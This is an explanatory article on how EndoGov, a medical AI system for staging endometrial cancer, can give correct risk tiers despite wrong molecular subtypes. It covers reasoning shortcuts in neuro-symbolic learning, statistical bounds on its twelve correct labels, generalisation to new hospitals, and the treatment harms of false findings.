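*How detrimental is coincidental correctness to coverage-based fault detection and localization?* (2021) measured the effect of coincidentally correct tests on Defects4J. After the researchers removed these tests, shortened test sets detected the defect in every program they studied. The effect on locating faults was less consistent. Coincidentally correct tests strongly impaired 11 of 52 measures of suspicion and mildly impaired 37, including the nine most popular or effective. For a considerable number of programs, removing the tests made the fault harder to locate.

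An engineer who looks for a weak stage in a medical AI system by checking only patients with wrong labels will miss errors that still led to the right label. This method would count EndoGov's twelve false triggers in favour of its molecular agent, because the tiers were correct.

### When a network learns the wrong concepts

Training can adjust a neural network's mistakes so that they lead to the right outputs, which doesn't happen with a programmer's mistakes. *Neuro-symbolic* AI systems combine a neural network, which turns raw data into concepts, with logical rules, which turn the concepts into labels. Developers usually train these systems on examples that include the correct label but not the correct concepts, because annotating concepts is expensive. Training then rewards any concepts that lead to the correct labels, even if the concepts are wrong.

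Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call the result a *reasoning shortcut*. By their definition, a network has learned a reasoning shortcut if it predicts the training labels as well as any network of its kind could, but its concepts do not match the true ones. In the simplest case, where each set of true concepts always produces the same learned concepts, two functions describe what happens:

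- *α* turns the true concepts *g* into the concepts that the network reports.
- *β* is the rule table, which turns concepts into a label.

The network has learned a shortcut if it predicts some concepts wrongly but the rules still give the right label for every training example. Formally, *β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data, although *α*(*g*) differs from *g* for at least one combination.

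The self-driving car that confuses pedestrians with red lights fits this definition. Suppose its network always swaps the two. The ordinary rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. In the emergency task, the car is an ambulance that may pass a red light if no pedestrian is in the way.

| What is on the road | What the network reports | Ordinary rule: correct action | Ordinary rule: car's action | Emergency rule: correct action | Emergency rule: car's action |
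|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go | **Stop** |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Under the ordinary rule, the car acts correctly in all four situations. The table contains every possible combination of the two concepts, so more data of the same kind cannot reveal the swap. The emergency rule reveals the swap because that rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently. An ambulance with the swapped concepts waits at a red light when nobody is in the way and drives on when a pedestrian is in front of it.

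The swap is one of 26 possible shortcuts. Three of the four combinations lead to "stop", and for each one, the network can report any of the three without changing the decision. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, only one of which is correct. The network must report the "go" combination correctly to reach the right decision, because no other combination leads to "go".

### Counting shortcuts in digit sums

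*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four pictures, A, B, C and D, which show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. A network has to learn which digit each picture shows, given that each digit appears once, A and D add up to 3, and B and C add up to 3.

Eight assignments satisfy these conditions:

| A | B | C | D |
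|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first assignment is correct, so the other seven are shortcuts. Annotating B as 1 leaves two assignments, the first and the third. (The paper gives four, which would be right if two pictures could show the same digit.) Also annotating A as 0 leaves only the correct one, so two annotated pictures are enough here.

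Takemura and colleagues also wrote a program that checks, before anyone trains a network, whether a set of rules allows only the intended concepts. If it finds shortcuts, a second program adds conditions until none remain. The check can be slow for large problems. The researchers proved that it is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### How often networks learn shortcuts

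Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested how often networks learn shortcuts when a task allows them. They used three common methods of combining networks with rules, and two tasks whose training data contained every combination of concepts. One task was to decide whether the number of 1s among three binary digits was odd or even, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. For each method and task, they trained networks until 30 of them predicted the labels almost perfectly. All of these networks had learned shortcuts in the first task, and between 83% and 100% had in the second, depending on the method.

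In further tests, they used the F1 score to compare the quality of the labels with that of the concepts. The score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, is high only if a network finds most examples of a category and raises few false alarms.

| Task | Method | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, with only 16 of 100 digit pairs in training | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
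| The same | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| The same | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Choosing a car's action from real driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

In the restricted digit task, the networks could swap even and odd digits and still get the sums right. Two of the methods produced nearly perfect sums while recognising almost no digits correctly.

The driving result is harder to judge because real scenes are hard to interpret and some of the concept annotations were poor. Even a network trained directly on the annotated concepts scored only 60.3 on them, compared with 39.4 for the network trained on actions alone. This difference of about 21 points is therefore a better estimate of the harm from training on actions alone than the gap to a perfect score.

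### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to annotate the concepts as well as the labels. In the driving task, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Annotation also takes a lot of work. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires examples of every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

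Training on a second task can help if it uses the same concepts in a different way. In one experiment, networks that learned only to add digits had concept scores of about 0, while networks that learned to add and multiply the same digits scored between 98.3 and 99.8. This approach requires a second set of labels, and not every second task rules out shortcuts. In their overview of the field, Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a network learns both the sum of two digits and which digit is larger, and a shortcut still fits all the data.

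More varied data can sometimes remove these shortcuts too. Suppose a network is trained only on pictures of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and pictures of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. It could read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6 and still output 9. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the first fixes the value of 5 and the other digits can then be worked out from it. This does not help the car, whose data already contain every combination.

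For the car, a developer could add a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the network then mistook a pedestrian for a red light while the real light was green, its output would break the rule. Adding a rule takes little work, but finding a suitable one takes an expert, and some tasks, such as addition, have none to add because their rules are already complete.

Another option is to restrict the network, for example by making it process each digit separately. In the two tasks with complete data, this reduced the share of networks with shortcuts to zero. But the networks in the restricted digit task also processed each digit separately and still learned shortcuts. The approach also requires inputs that divide neatly into objects, and street scenes do not.

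Developers can also make a network reconstruct the picture from its concepts, which discourages it from giving two different digits the same name. Reconstruction cannot prevent the network from consistently swapping digits' names, because the swapped names still contain all the information needed to rebuild the picture. On the restricted digit task, reconstruction alone left the concept scores at or below 0.1. Combining reconstruction with some concept annotations and a penalty that encourages the network to use all the concepts raised the score to 96.2 for DeepProbLog and 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47.2 for Semantic Loss.

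If none of these remedies is practical, a method called *bears* can at least show which concepts to distrust. It trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to learn different concepts. One might take pedestrians for red lights while another does the opposite, but all of them should agree on green lights, which the rules treat differently. The concepts they disagree on are the doubtful ones. The method needs no concept annotations, but it requires training about five to ten networks instead of one and doesn't remove the shortcuts.

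### One-off coincidence or learned shortcut?

In a one-off coincidence, the circumstances of a single case happen to make the label right despite an error, whereas a reasoning shortcut is a consistent way of misreading the data that gives the right label throughout training.

EndoGov's false triggers appear to be coincidences. Its DNA route involves no learning. For its RNA route, Dai and colleagues calculated the subtype averages from patients with known subtypes. They did not train this stage to produce correct tiers, so training did not reward wrong subtypes that lead to correct tiers.

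A network that always mistook NSMP tumours for p53abn would assign the right tier to every stage III patient but the wrong tier to most early-stage patients. Developers who trained it on tiers from a mixed group would soon notice the mistake. But if they trained it only on stage III patients, training on those labels would not correct the mistake, and the network could learn it as a shortcut.

An error can also be systematic without being a shortcut. In the CPTAC cohort, EndoGov repeatedly mistook p53abn tumours for NSMP, but 15 of those patients received the wrong tier, so the error was visible in the labels.

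Testing on more kinds of patients will eventually expose an error hidden by coincidence, because some patients will lack the circumstances that hid it. But no number of ordinary test drives will expose a shortcut like the car's. To find it, developers have to check the concepts themselves or change the rule that uses them.

Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm if the rules and conditions stay the same and users need only accurate labels. It becomes a problem when someone relies on the system's explanations or reuses its concepts for another purpose, as with the ambulance.

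## What do twelve correct labels out of twelve say about the next patient?

Twelve correct labels in twelve cases cannot rule out a failure rate of one in five, and they are evidence only about patients like those twelve. For other patients, the failure rate depends mainly on how many of those with a false trigger already belong in the tier that the trigger imposes. The calculations in this section use published counts, but Dai and colleagues did not make them.

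### The chance of a right label after a false trigger

After a false trigger, the label is right only if the patient already belonged in the tier that the trigger imposes:

P(label right | false trigger) = P(true tier = imposed tier | false trigger)

The vertical bar means "given". A false p53abn finding puts the patient in the high-risk tier, unless the tumour has not grown into the muscle. The chance that the label is correct is then the share of falsely flagged patients who really are at high risk.

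That share depends on the patients as well as the system. Let *h* be the share of NSMP patients who belong in the high tier. Let *a* be the rate of false p53abn findings among them, and *b* the rate among all other NSMP patients. Then:

P(label right | false p53abn) = *ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

If the system makes this mistake equally often in both groups, *a* equals *b* and the formula reduces to *h*. With 20% of NSMP patients at high risk, 20% of false p53abn findings would lead to the right label. If the mistake were three times as common in high-risk patients, the figure would be 43%.

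A ratio of about three is realistic. In the Canadian cohort of Darbandsari and colleagues, the image classifier flagged 39 NSMP tumours as p53abn, and 18 of those patients were already at high risk. Of the 193 NSMP patients in the cohort's summary table, at most about 43 had an advanced stage or a non-endometrioid tumour, the features that would put them at high risk. The classifier therefore flagged at least 42% of high-risk NSMP patients and at most 14% of the others.

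In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Humpherys and Jones (2026) argue that, in medical AI generally, the risk among patients whom a model labels with a condition differs from the risk among patients who have it, because the labelled group includes patients it mislabelled. Patients labelled p53abn, for example, include some with NSMP tumours, whose outlook is usually better.

### How much a perfect run can rule out

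If each false trigger independently has the same chance *p* of leading to a wrong tier, the chance of twelve right tiers in a row is (1 − *p*)¹². If *p* were 10%, a perfect run would still occur 28% of the time.

The usual way to set a limit is to find the value of *p* at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* cases without a failure, it is:

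upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| False trigger | Right tiers | Upper bound on failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 12 of 12 | 22% | 25% |
| p53abn | 8 of 8 | 31% | 38% |
| MMRd | 3 of 3 | 63% | 100% |
| POLEmut | 1 of 1 | 95% | No useful answer |

The last column uses a shortcut that drug-safety researchers call the *rule of three*, which puts the bound at 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples of more than 30, so the exact formula is better for twelve labels.

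The separate rows are more informative than the total because the three triggers impose different tiers and fail for different patients. The bounds depend on which of the paper's two counts is right. If only 11 of the 12 tiers were correct, the overall bound rises to 34%, and if the incorrect one was for a p53abn case, the bound for that trigger rises to 47%.

Lowering the p53abn bound to 5% would require 59 false findings, all with the correct tier. At EndoGov's rate of 8 false p53abn findings among 188 NSMP patients, collecting 59 would require about 1,400 NSMP patients.

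Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It assumes every success rate is equally likely at the outset, and after twelve successes the estimated chance that the next label is right is 13/14, or 93%. That assumption leaves out what is already known about NSMP patients, most of whom do not belong in the high tier.

When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For EndoGov, comparing the system's label with the reference tier would miss a failure if both were wrong in the same way.

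### A thousand patients with NSMP tumours

Estimating what would happen in ordinary practice requires a realistic mix of patients. In *Clinicopathologic vs. Molecular Integrated Prognostication of Endometrial Carcinoma by European Guidelines*, Loukovaara, Pasanen and Bützow (2022) applied the 2021 European guideline to 604 women who had surgery in Helsinki and were not selected by risk. Of the 218 with NSMP tumours, 114 (52%) were at low risk, 33 at intermediate risk, 33 at high-intermediate risk and 32 at high risk, and six had advanced or metastatic disease. EndoGov's four-tier scheme would put the last two groups in the high tier, which would contain 38 of the 218 women (17%).

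EndoGov's rate of false p53abn findings is 4.3% (8 in 188). At that rate, there would be about 43 false findings among 1,000 NSMP patients. The table shows the expected true tiers of those patients under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Truly low | Truly intermediate or high-intermediate | Truly high (label right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki mix (52% low), errors equally common in all tiers | 22.3 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
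| 80% low, 10% in the middle tiers, 10% high, errors equally common in all tiers | 34.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Helsinki mix, errors three times as common in high-risk patients | 16.5 | 9.6 | 16.5 |

If the patient mix matched Helsinki's and errors were spread evenly, about 22 low-risk patients would move to the high tier. If 80% of patients were at low risk, 34 would. The system makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but the share of those mistakes that end in the right tier falls from 17% to 10%. Even if the errors were skewed towards high-risk patients as strongly as in the Canadian data, 16 or 17 low-risk patients would still move.

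These figures slightly overstate the number of moves to the high tier because they don't account for the exception for tumours without muscle invasion. The error rate is also uncertain, since eight cases in 188 are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 8%. The number of affected patients could therefore be half or twice as large.

### Was the run luck?

If the false p53abn findings had occurred at random among NSMP patients, eight matches in a row would be very unlikely. According to the counts in Dai and colleagues, EndoGov recognised 176 NSMP tumours and sent 143 of them down the soft path. The other 33 (19%) must have matched a hard rule for advanced stage or an aggressive tumour type, and those rules all give the high tier. If 19% is the right share of high-risk patients, the chance that eight randomly chosen NSMP patients all belong in the high tier is about 1 in 650,000, and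 the chance that at least seven do is about 1 in 18,000.

Each correct label may be a coincidence, but the whole run needs another explanation. Eight matches would have even a 5% chance only if about 69% of the falsely flagged patients belonged in the high tier.

Advanced or aggressive tumours may resemble p53abn tumours, so the system may make this mistake mainly in patients who are at high risk anyway. The Canadian results support this. Darbandsari and colleagues also examined tumours from TCGA, the collection that supplied EndoGov's main cohort. There, the 21 NSMP tumours that their classifier flagged had more of the large-scale DNA damage typical of p53abn than other NSMP tumours did.

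RNA, which EndoGov's fallback route uses, provides weaker support. The flagged tumours had no distinct gene-activity profile. Some signalling pathways were more active in both the flagged and p53abn tumours, but the individual genes involved hardly overlapped.

The Canadian ratio is also too small to explain the run. If errors are three times as common in high-risk patients, about 41% of false p53abn findings would match, and the chance of eight matches in a row would be roughly 1 in 1,300. For 69% to match, errors would have to be nearly ten times as common in high-risk patients. That may be true of EndoGov's molecular agent, since it works differently from the image classifier, but nobody has measured this.

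A second explanation is that the reference label shares the system's error. If the researchers took a patient's reference subtype from a record that said NSMP, but her reference tier from another that said p53abn, the system would appear to have the wrong subtype and the right tier, whatever her stage. This would account for all twelve matches, including those with false MMRd and POLEmut findings, which a resemblance to p53abn cannot explain.

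There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it is possible because the paper's sets of reference labels conflict. A related possibility is that some of the triggers were not false, because the reference subtype was wrong, as sequencing suggested for eight of the flagged Canadian tumours.

The third possible explanation is selection, as the cohort may contain unusually many high-risk patients. p53abn tumours are more common in it than in Helsinki, at 29% compared with 11%, but the high-risk share among NSMP patients is nearly the same, at 19% and 17%. Selection could still matter if the researchers had left out patients whose labels were wrong. This is unlikely because the count of false triggers covers all 188 NSMP patients in the cohort, although the researchers excluded twelve borderline cases from their separate trigger audit.

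Selection is therefore the weakest of the three explanations. The published figures are not enough to choose between the other two, but a list of the patients with their stage, tumour type and both reference labels probably would be.

| Explanation | What the records of the eight p53abn cases should contain | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk tumours resemble p53abn | Advanced stage or an aggressive tumour type in nearly every case | Compare the false p53abn rate in high-risk and other NSMP patients |
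| The reference label shares the error | Some early, low-grade tumours with a high reference tier | Recalculate each tier with the subtype set to NSMP, then repeat the p53 stain and sequence *TP53* |
| Selection | Typical features of NSMP patients in a cohort with many at high risk | Run the system on every patient treated at one hospital over a fixed period |

Publishing such a list would be easy because TCGA's patient codes are public and Dai and colleagues already give them for a few example cases. Other researchers could then also check whether the eight patients are among the 21 that the Canadian group's classifier flagged.

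If high-risk tumours resemble p53abn, a low-risk patient is less likely than others to receive a false p53abn finding, but any such finding will still put her in the wrong tier. If the reference labels share the error, some of the twelve labels counted as correct may also have put low-risk patients in the wrong tier.

### A new hospital

A hospital that treats more early-stage cancer has a smaller *h*, so fewer of its false p53abn findings will lead to the right tier, even with the same software. A system tested on one group of patients can therefore look safer than it will be for another.

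One pneumonia detector performed worse when it was tested on a new population. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

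On new X-rays from the same two institutions, the network reached 0.931. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, it reached 0.815.

The patient mix was partly the cause. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. The images contained enough information to do this, since a separate network identified an X-ray's institution more than 99.9% of the time. Within a single institution, where that information couldn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The Indiana result was therefore close to the network's real ability to detect pneumonia, and the higher score had depended on the mix of patients in the test.

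Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions. When both institutions had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When one had roughly ten times the other's rate, the network scored higher on its own test data but not in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the gap between the two scores is uncertain, and the researchers could not rule out the effect of other differences between the sites.

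The accuracy of current systems still varies with the patients they are used on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used American model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, even though each had tuned the model to its own past patients. It did worst at the two systems that were each a single large specialist centre, where patients had more complex illnesses.

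*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of models for intensive care, found that performance tended to drop at new hospitals, but by less than earlier studies had suggested.

### A new test or a revised guideline

Changing the laboratory test alters *a* and *b*. Suppose a hospital replaces RNA analysis with a more accurate test whose few remaining errors come from mislabelled samples and so affect patients at random. The share of false triggers with the right tier would then fall to *h*. With the Helsinki mix, 10 random errors would produce about eight wrong tiers. The 43 errors in the last row of the 1,000-patient table would produce 26 wrong tiers, even though a larger share of them end in the right tier. A high share of correct labels after false triggers therefore does not show that a test is better.

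The error rate can also change even when the test stays the same. Darbandsari and colleagues' classifier flagged 20% of NSMP tumours in one Canadian cohort but 6% in another, which was drawn from 26 hospitals.

The effect of a false p53abn finding also depends on the guideline used. The 2021 European guideline has one version for hospitals that test for molecular subtypes and another for those that do not. A false finding would put most NSMP patients in the wrong tier under the first version but could not change any patient's tier under the second.

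Loukovaara and colleagues compared the two versions in their Helsinki patients. Adding the subtype moved 36 of the 604 patients (6%) to a different risk group, including 26 with p53abn tumours who moved up to high risk. A false p53abn finding can wrongly move a patient up to high risk in the same way.

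## What happens when the same error hits a low-risk patient?

A false p53abn finding moves a low-risk patient up two or three risk tiers, depending on whether her tumour has grown into the muscle of the uterus. If it has, doctors would normally recommend radiotherapy and chemotherapy to a woman who needs no treatment after surgery. Dai and colleagues briefly warn of this outcome, and a patient they describe elsewhere in their paper can serve as an example.

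### One patient with one changed finding

The patient, TCGA-D1-A17N, had a grade 2 endometrioid NSMP tumour at stage IA. EndoGov's three agents disagreed about her:

- The pathology agent suggested the high-intermediate tier, with a confidence of 0.5, because the tissue image partly resembled a grade 3 tumour.
- The molecular agent reported NSMP and suggested the intermediate tier, with a confidence of 0.6.
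- The clinical agent suggested the low tier, with a confidence of 0.9.

No hard rule matched, so the case followed the soft path. The system retrieved 20 guideline passages and applied the rule for low-grade stage IA NSMP tumours. That rule gave the low tier, which matched the reference label.

Suppose the molecular agent had reported p53abn and nothing else had changed. The p53abn rule would have matched immediately, and the clinical agent's confident "low" would not have affected the result. The system would also have reported full confidence in that result.

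Dai and colleagues do not report whether this tumour had grown into the muscle, so the table covers both possibilities. It assumes no cancer cells in the vessels. The 2021 entries follow the summary in *Impact of Coexisting Adenomyosis on the Histopathological, Immunohistochemical, and Molecular Features* (D'Asta, Monaco and colleagues, 2026), and the current entries follow the 2025 guideline by Concin and colleagues.

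| Finding and rules | No muscle invasion | Invasion of less than half the muscle |
|---|---|---|
| NSMP (correct), EndoGov | Low | Low |
| False p53abn, EndoGov | High-intermediate | High |
| False p53abn, 2021 European guideline | Intermediate | High |
| False p53abn, current European guideline | Uncertain | High |

EndoGov's exception for tumours without muscle invasion reduces the effect of the error, but the software does not always apply it correctly. In two patients with real p53abn tumours, it used the exception when it should have used the general rule. If it instead used the general rule when the exception applied, it would put a patient with a false p53abn finding and no muscle invasion in the high tier.

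### What each tier means for treatment

Concin and colleagues recommend the following treatment after surgery. Brachytherapy delivers radiation from a source inside the vagina, and external beam radiotherapy delivers it to the whole pelvis from outside the body.

| Tier | Main recommendation | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No further treatment | None listed |
| Intermediate | Consider brachytherapy | No treatment, especially for patients under 60 or with low-grade tumours |
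| High-intermediate | External beam radiotherapy | Brachytherapy, or no treatment for some patients with clear lymph nodes |
| High | External beam radiotherapy with chemotherapy | Chemotherapy with or without brachytherapy |
| Uncertain, early stage | Generally no treatment | None listed |

If the example patient's tumour had grown into the muscle, the false finding would take her from no treatment to the most intensive option under all three sets of rules.

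If the tumour has not invaded the muscle, the harm would come largely from EndoGov's own rule. Its high-intermediate tier points to external beam radiotherapy, whereas the current guideline generally advises against treating such a tumour even if it really is p53abn. The 2021 guideline did not recommend treatment either, because the effect of treatment was uncertain (Giustozzi, Salutari and colleagues, 2021, *Refining Adjuvant Therapy for Endometrial Cancer*). A doctor who did not rely on the tier alone might therefore spare the patient radiotherapy.

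The error can also affect the operation, since Concin and colleagues encourage laboratories to determine the subtype from a biopsy before surgery. Surgeons can consider leaving the ovaries in place in women under 45 who have not reached menopause, but only if the tumour is at an early stage and has a low-risk subtype. A false p53abn result would remove that option. It could also lead to more extensive lymph node surgery if the surgeon could not find the sentinel nodes, the first that cancer cells would reach.

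### Where the guideline has moved away from EndoGov's rules

The current European guideline differs from EndoGov's rules in several ways that affect what a false finding does.

| Tumour | EndoGov | 2021 European guideline | Current European guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| p53abn, stage IA, no muscle invasion | High-intermediate | Intermediate | Uncertain |
| MMRd, stage IA, low-grade | Intermediate | Low | Low |
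| NSMP, stage IA, low-grade, some muscle invasion, no oestrogen receptors | Low | Low | High |
| POLEmut, stage III | Low | No tier, for lack of data | Uncertain |

The third row could apply to the example patient. EndoGov's rules do not use oestrogen receptor status, and Dai and colleagues do not report hers. If her tumour lacked oestrogen receptors and had grown into the muscle, the current guideline would already place her in the high tier. A false p53abn finding would then give the correct label by coincidence, and EndoGov's original "low" would be wrong.

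The current guideline also uses a 2023 staging system in which the subtype can change the stage. A p53abn tumour that has grown into the muscle of the uterus but not spread beyond the uterus is stage IIC, whatever its grade. A false p53abn finding would therefore move the example patient from stage IA to stage IIC. A doctor who later checked the subtype against the stage might take the stage as independent support, although it came from the same mistake.

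### The harm and benefit of chemoradiotherapy

The main evidence on combining radiotherapy and chemotherapy comes from PORTEC-3, an international randomised trial. *Adjuvant chemoradiotherapy versus radiotherapy alone in women with high-risk endometrial cancer (PORTEC-3)* compared radiotherapy alone, given in 27 sessions over more than five weeks, with the same radiotherapy plus two cycles of the drug cisplatin, followed by four cycles of carboplatin and paclitaxel. Every participant had a high-risk tumour by the criteria of the time, so the trial did not test the treatment on women like the example patient.

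Two years later, 25% of women who had received both treatments reported "quite a bit" or "very much" tingling or numbness, compared with 6% of those who had radiotherapy alone. These figures come from *Adjuvant chemoradiotherapy versus radiotherapy alone for women with high-risk endometrial cancer (PORTEC-3)*, which links the symptom to fatigue and a lower quality of life. Severe side effects were also more common with chemotherapy at first, but the difference was gone by 12 months.

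The benefit varied with the stage and subtype of the tumour:

| Result at five years | Both treatments | Radiotherapy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, all patients | 81.4% | 76.1% |
| Free of treatment failure, all patients | 76.5% | 69.1% |
| Alive, stage III | 78% | 68% |
| Free of recurrence, p53abn | 58.6% | 36.2% |

The difference in overall survival was not statistically significant in the trial's first full analysis but became significant with longer follow-up. For patients at stages I and II, the difference was only 2 percentage points.

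Gierulska and colleagues report that chemotherapy did not benefit patients with MMRd tumours, and that patients with POLEmut tumours did very well in both groups. Koskas, Amant and colleagues (2021) report in *Cancer of the corpus uteri* that patients with NSMP tumours benefited somewhat, mainly at stage III. These subtype results come from a later analysis of tissue from about two-thirds of the participants, and no prospective trial had confirmed them when Giustozzi and colleagues reviewed them.

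A false p53abn finding would make it seem that the example patient could expect the 22-point gain in the table's last row. Her tumour is really early-stage NSMP, so she has far less to gain. Koskas and colleagues cite a Danish study of low-risk women in which 96% were alive five years after surgery alone.

The current guideline defines low risk as fewer than 8 recurrences per 100 patients within five years, so even a perfect treatment could prevent fewer than 8 per 100 in that time. If side effects were as common as in PORTEC-3, adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy would leave about 19 more women per 100 with marked tingling or numbness at two years. The radiotherapy would do further harm, which the trial could not measure because both groups received it.

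### Other false triggers do different harm

A false POLEmut finding would not change the example patient's treatment, because she belongs in the low tier anyway. But the same error could cause patients at higher risk to miss treatment they need. In EndoGov, a false POLEmut finding overrides even a real p53abn finding. A woman with an invasive p53abn tumour would then receive no treatment after surgery, although p53abn patients gained the most from chemoradiotherapy in PORTEC-3.

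The current guideline offers some protection against this error at stage III. It makes no firm recommendation for POLEmut tumours that have spread this far and advises a team of specialists to discuss each case before reducing treatment, whereas EndoGov simply assigns the low tier.

A false finding of mismatch repair deficiency (MMRd) would move the example patient to EndoGov's intermediate tier, where doctors might consider brachytherapy. She would stay in the low tier under both European guidelines. The finding could still prompt needless genetic testing, because MMRd is sometimes a sign of Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of several cancers.

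Gierulska and colleagues estimate that inherited mismatch repair mutations cause about 3% of all endometrial cancers and 10% of MMRd ones. MMRd tumours make up 28% of the total, so they account for nearly all the inherited cases. A woman whose tumour is wrongly labelled MMRd is therefore very unlikely to carry such a mutation, but counselling and a blood test could still worry her and her relatives needlessly.

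Laboratories may catch this error first. Concin and colleagues recommend staining every endometrial tumour for mismatch repair proteins, and a normal result would contradict a false MMRd finding based on RNA.

### Care can go wrong even when the tier is right

EndoGov's twelve false triggers harmed nobody, because Dai and colleagues ran the system on archived records. If doctors had relied on its output, a correct tier would not have guaranteed correct care, because the subtype also affects decisions within a tier.

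The choice of drugs is one such decision. For stage III MMRd tumours, Concin and colleagues advise doctors to consider chemotherapy with an immune checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that helps the immune system attack the cancer. A stage III patient with a false MMRd finding could be correctly classed as high-risk and still receive this drug because of a defect her tumour does not have.

A false p53abn finding matters less for a stage III NSMP patient, because the guideline recommends chemoradiotherapy for both subtypes. It could still mislead her about how much the treatment would help. If the cancer were advanced, the false finding might also prompt a test for HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target.

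Subtype can also determine which clinical trial a patient enters. Giustozzi and colleagues describe RAINBO, a programme of four parallel trials, one for each subtype. The p53abn trial tests two years of the drug niraparib after chemoradiotherapy. The NSMP trial compares radiotherapy plus hormone treatment with radiotherapy plus chemotherapy. A misclassified patient could enter the wrong trial and receive a drug meant for another kind of tumour. Enough such patients would also make the trial's results less clear.

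Missed findings can do similar damage. If a laboratory mistook a low-grade stage IA MMRd tumour for NSMP, the current guideline would put the patient in the low tier either way, and she would correctly receive no further treatment. But if she had Lynch syndrome, doctors might not refer her for genetic counselling, and she and her relatives could then miss regular checks for related cancers. If their reference labels are right, none of the twelve patients would have faced this problem, because all had NSMP tumours.

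### When is treatment worth its harm?

Treatment is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and whether it does depends on the patient's risk. The risk at which the two are equal is called the *treatment threshold*. Over-treatment means treating someone whose risk is below that threshold.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* includes a set of example costs that can be used to calculate a threshold:

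| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 15 | 5 |
| Do not treat | 95 | 0 |

Here, "has the disease" can stand for a cancer that will return without further treatment. If *p* is the probability of that, the expected costs are:

- treating: 15*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 10*p*
- not treating: 95*p*

Treating and not treating are equally good when 5 = 85*p*, so the threshold is a risk of 5/85, or about 5.9%. A patient with a 5% risk is better off without treatment, and one with a 30% risk is better off with it.

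These costs are for a mild and very effective treatment. Chemoradiotherapy is harsher. If the treatment itself costs 20 instead of 5 and everything else stays the same, the expected cost of treating becomes 20 + 10*p*, and the threshold rises to 20/85, or 23.5%. The table compares the two mistakes under each assumption.

| | Treatment costs 5 | Treatment costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment threshold | 5.9% | 23.5% |
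| Loss from treating a patient with a 5% risk | 0.75 | 15.75 |
| Loss from not treating a patient with a 30% risk | 20.5 | 5.5 |

With the mild treatment, failing to treat one high-risk patient does as much harm as needlessly treating 27 low-risk patients. With the harsh treatment, needlessly treating one low-risk patient does nearly three times as much harm as failing to treat one high-risk patient. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that either mistake can be the worse one, depending on the treatment. A less effective treatment would raise the threshold further.

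Humpherys and Jones argue that a system should include its uncertainty in later calculations instead of treating the most likely label as fact. Suppose a patient's risk of recurrence is 30% if her tumour is p53abn and 5% if it is NSMP, and the system considers p53abn 60% likely. Her overall risk is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. That is below the 23.5% threshold, so she should not have the harsh treatment. A system that reports only "p53abn" would use the 30% figure and recommend the treatment.

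EndoGov makes this mistake whenever an uncertain RNA match activates a hard rule, because the molecular agent's uncertainty does not carry over to the final label.

### Is it safer to err towards treatment?

There is a reasonable case for caution in cancer care. Koskas and colleagues call the outlook after a recurrence "dismal" and cite a study in which patients tended to prefer treatment that prevents recurrence. For p53abn tumours, missing a real finding could deprive the patient of a large benefit.

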